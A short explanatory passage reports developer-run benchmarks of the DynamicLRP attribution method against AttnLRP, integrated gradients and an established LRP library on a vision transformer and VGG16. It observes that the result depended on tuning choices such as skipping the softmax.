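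In its developers' own tests, DynamicLRP matched specialised programs. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 for the area between the deletion curves, while integrated gradients scored 0.10. DynamicLRP explained 9.7 images per second compared with 6.0, but used 1.6 GB of memory instead of 0.96 GB. On the older image network VGG16, it scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for an established LRP library.

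For the vision transformer, however, Lee and Millan Arias had tuned the gamma-rule and told the software to skip the softmax and send relevance only through the values. The tie is a second sign, after the gap of 0.13 in Achtibat and colleagues' tests, that the softmax rule makes little difference on vision transformers. A general set of rules saves writing new code for each model, but someone must still decide which factors to hold constant, as they did here, because the list of operations doesn't determine that choice.
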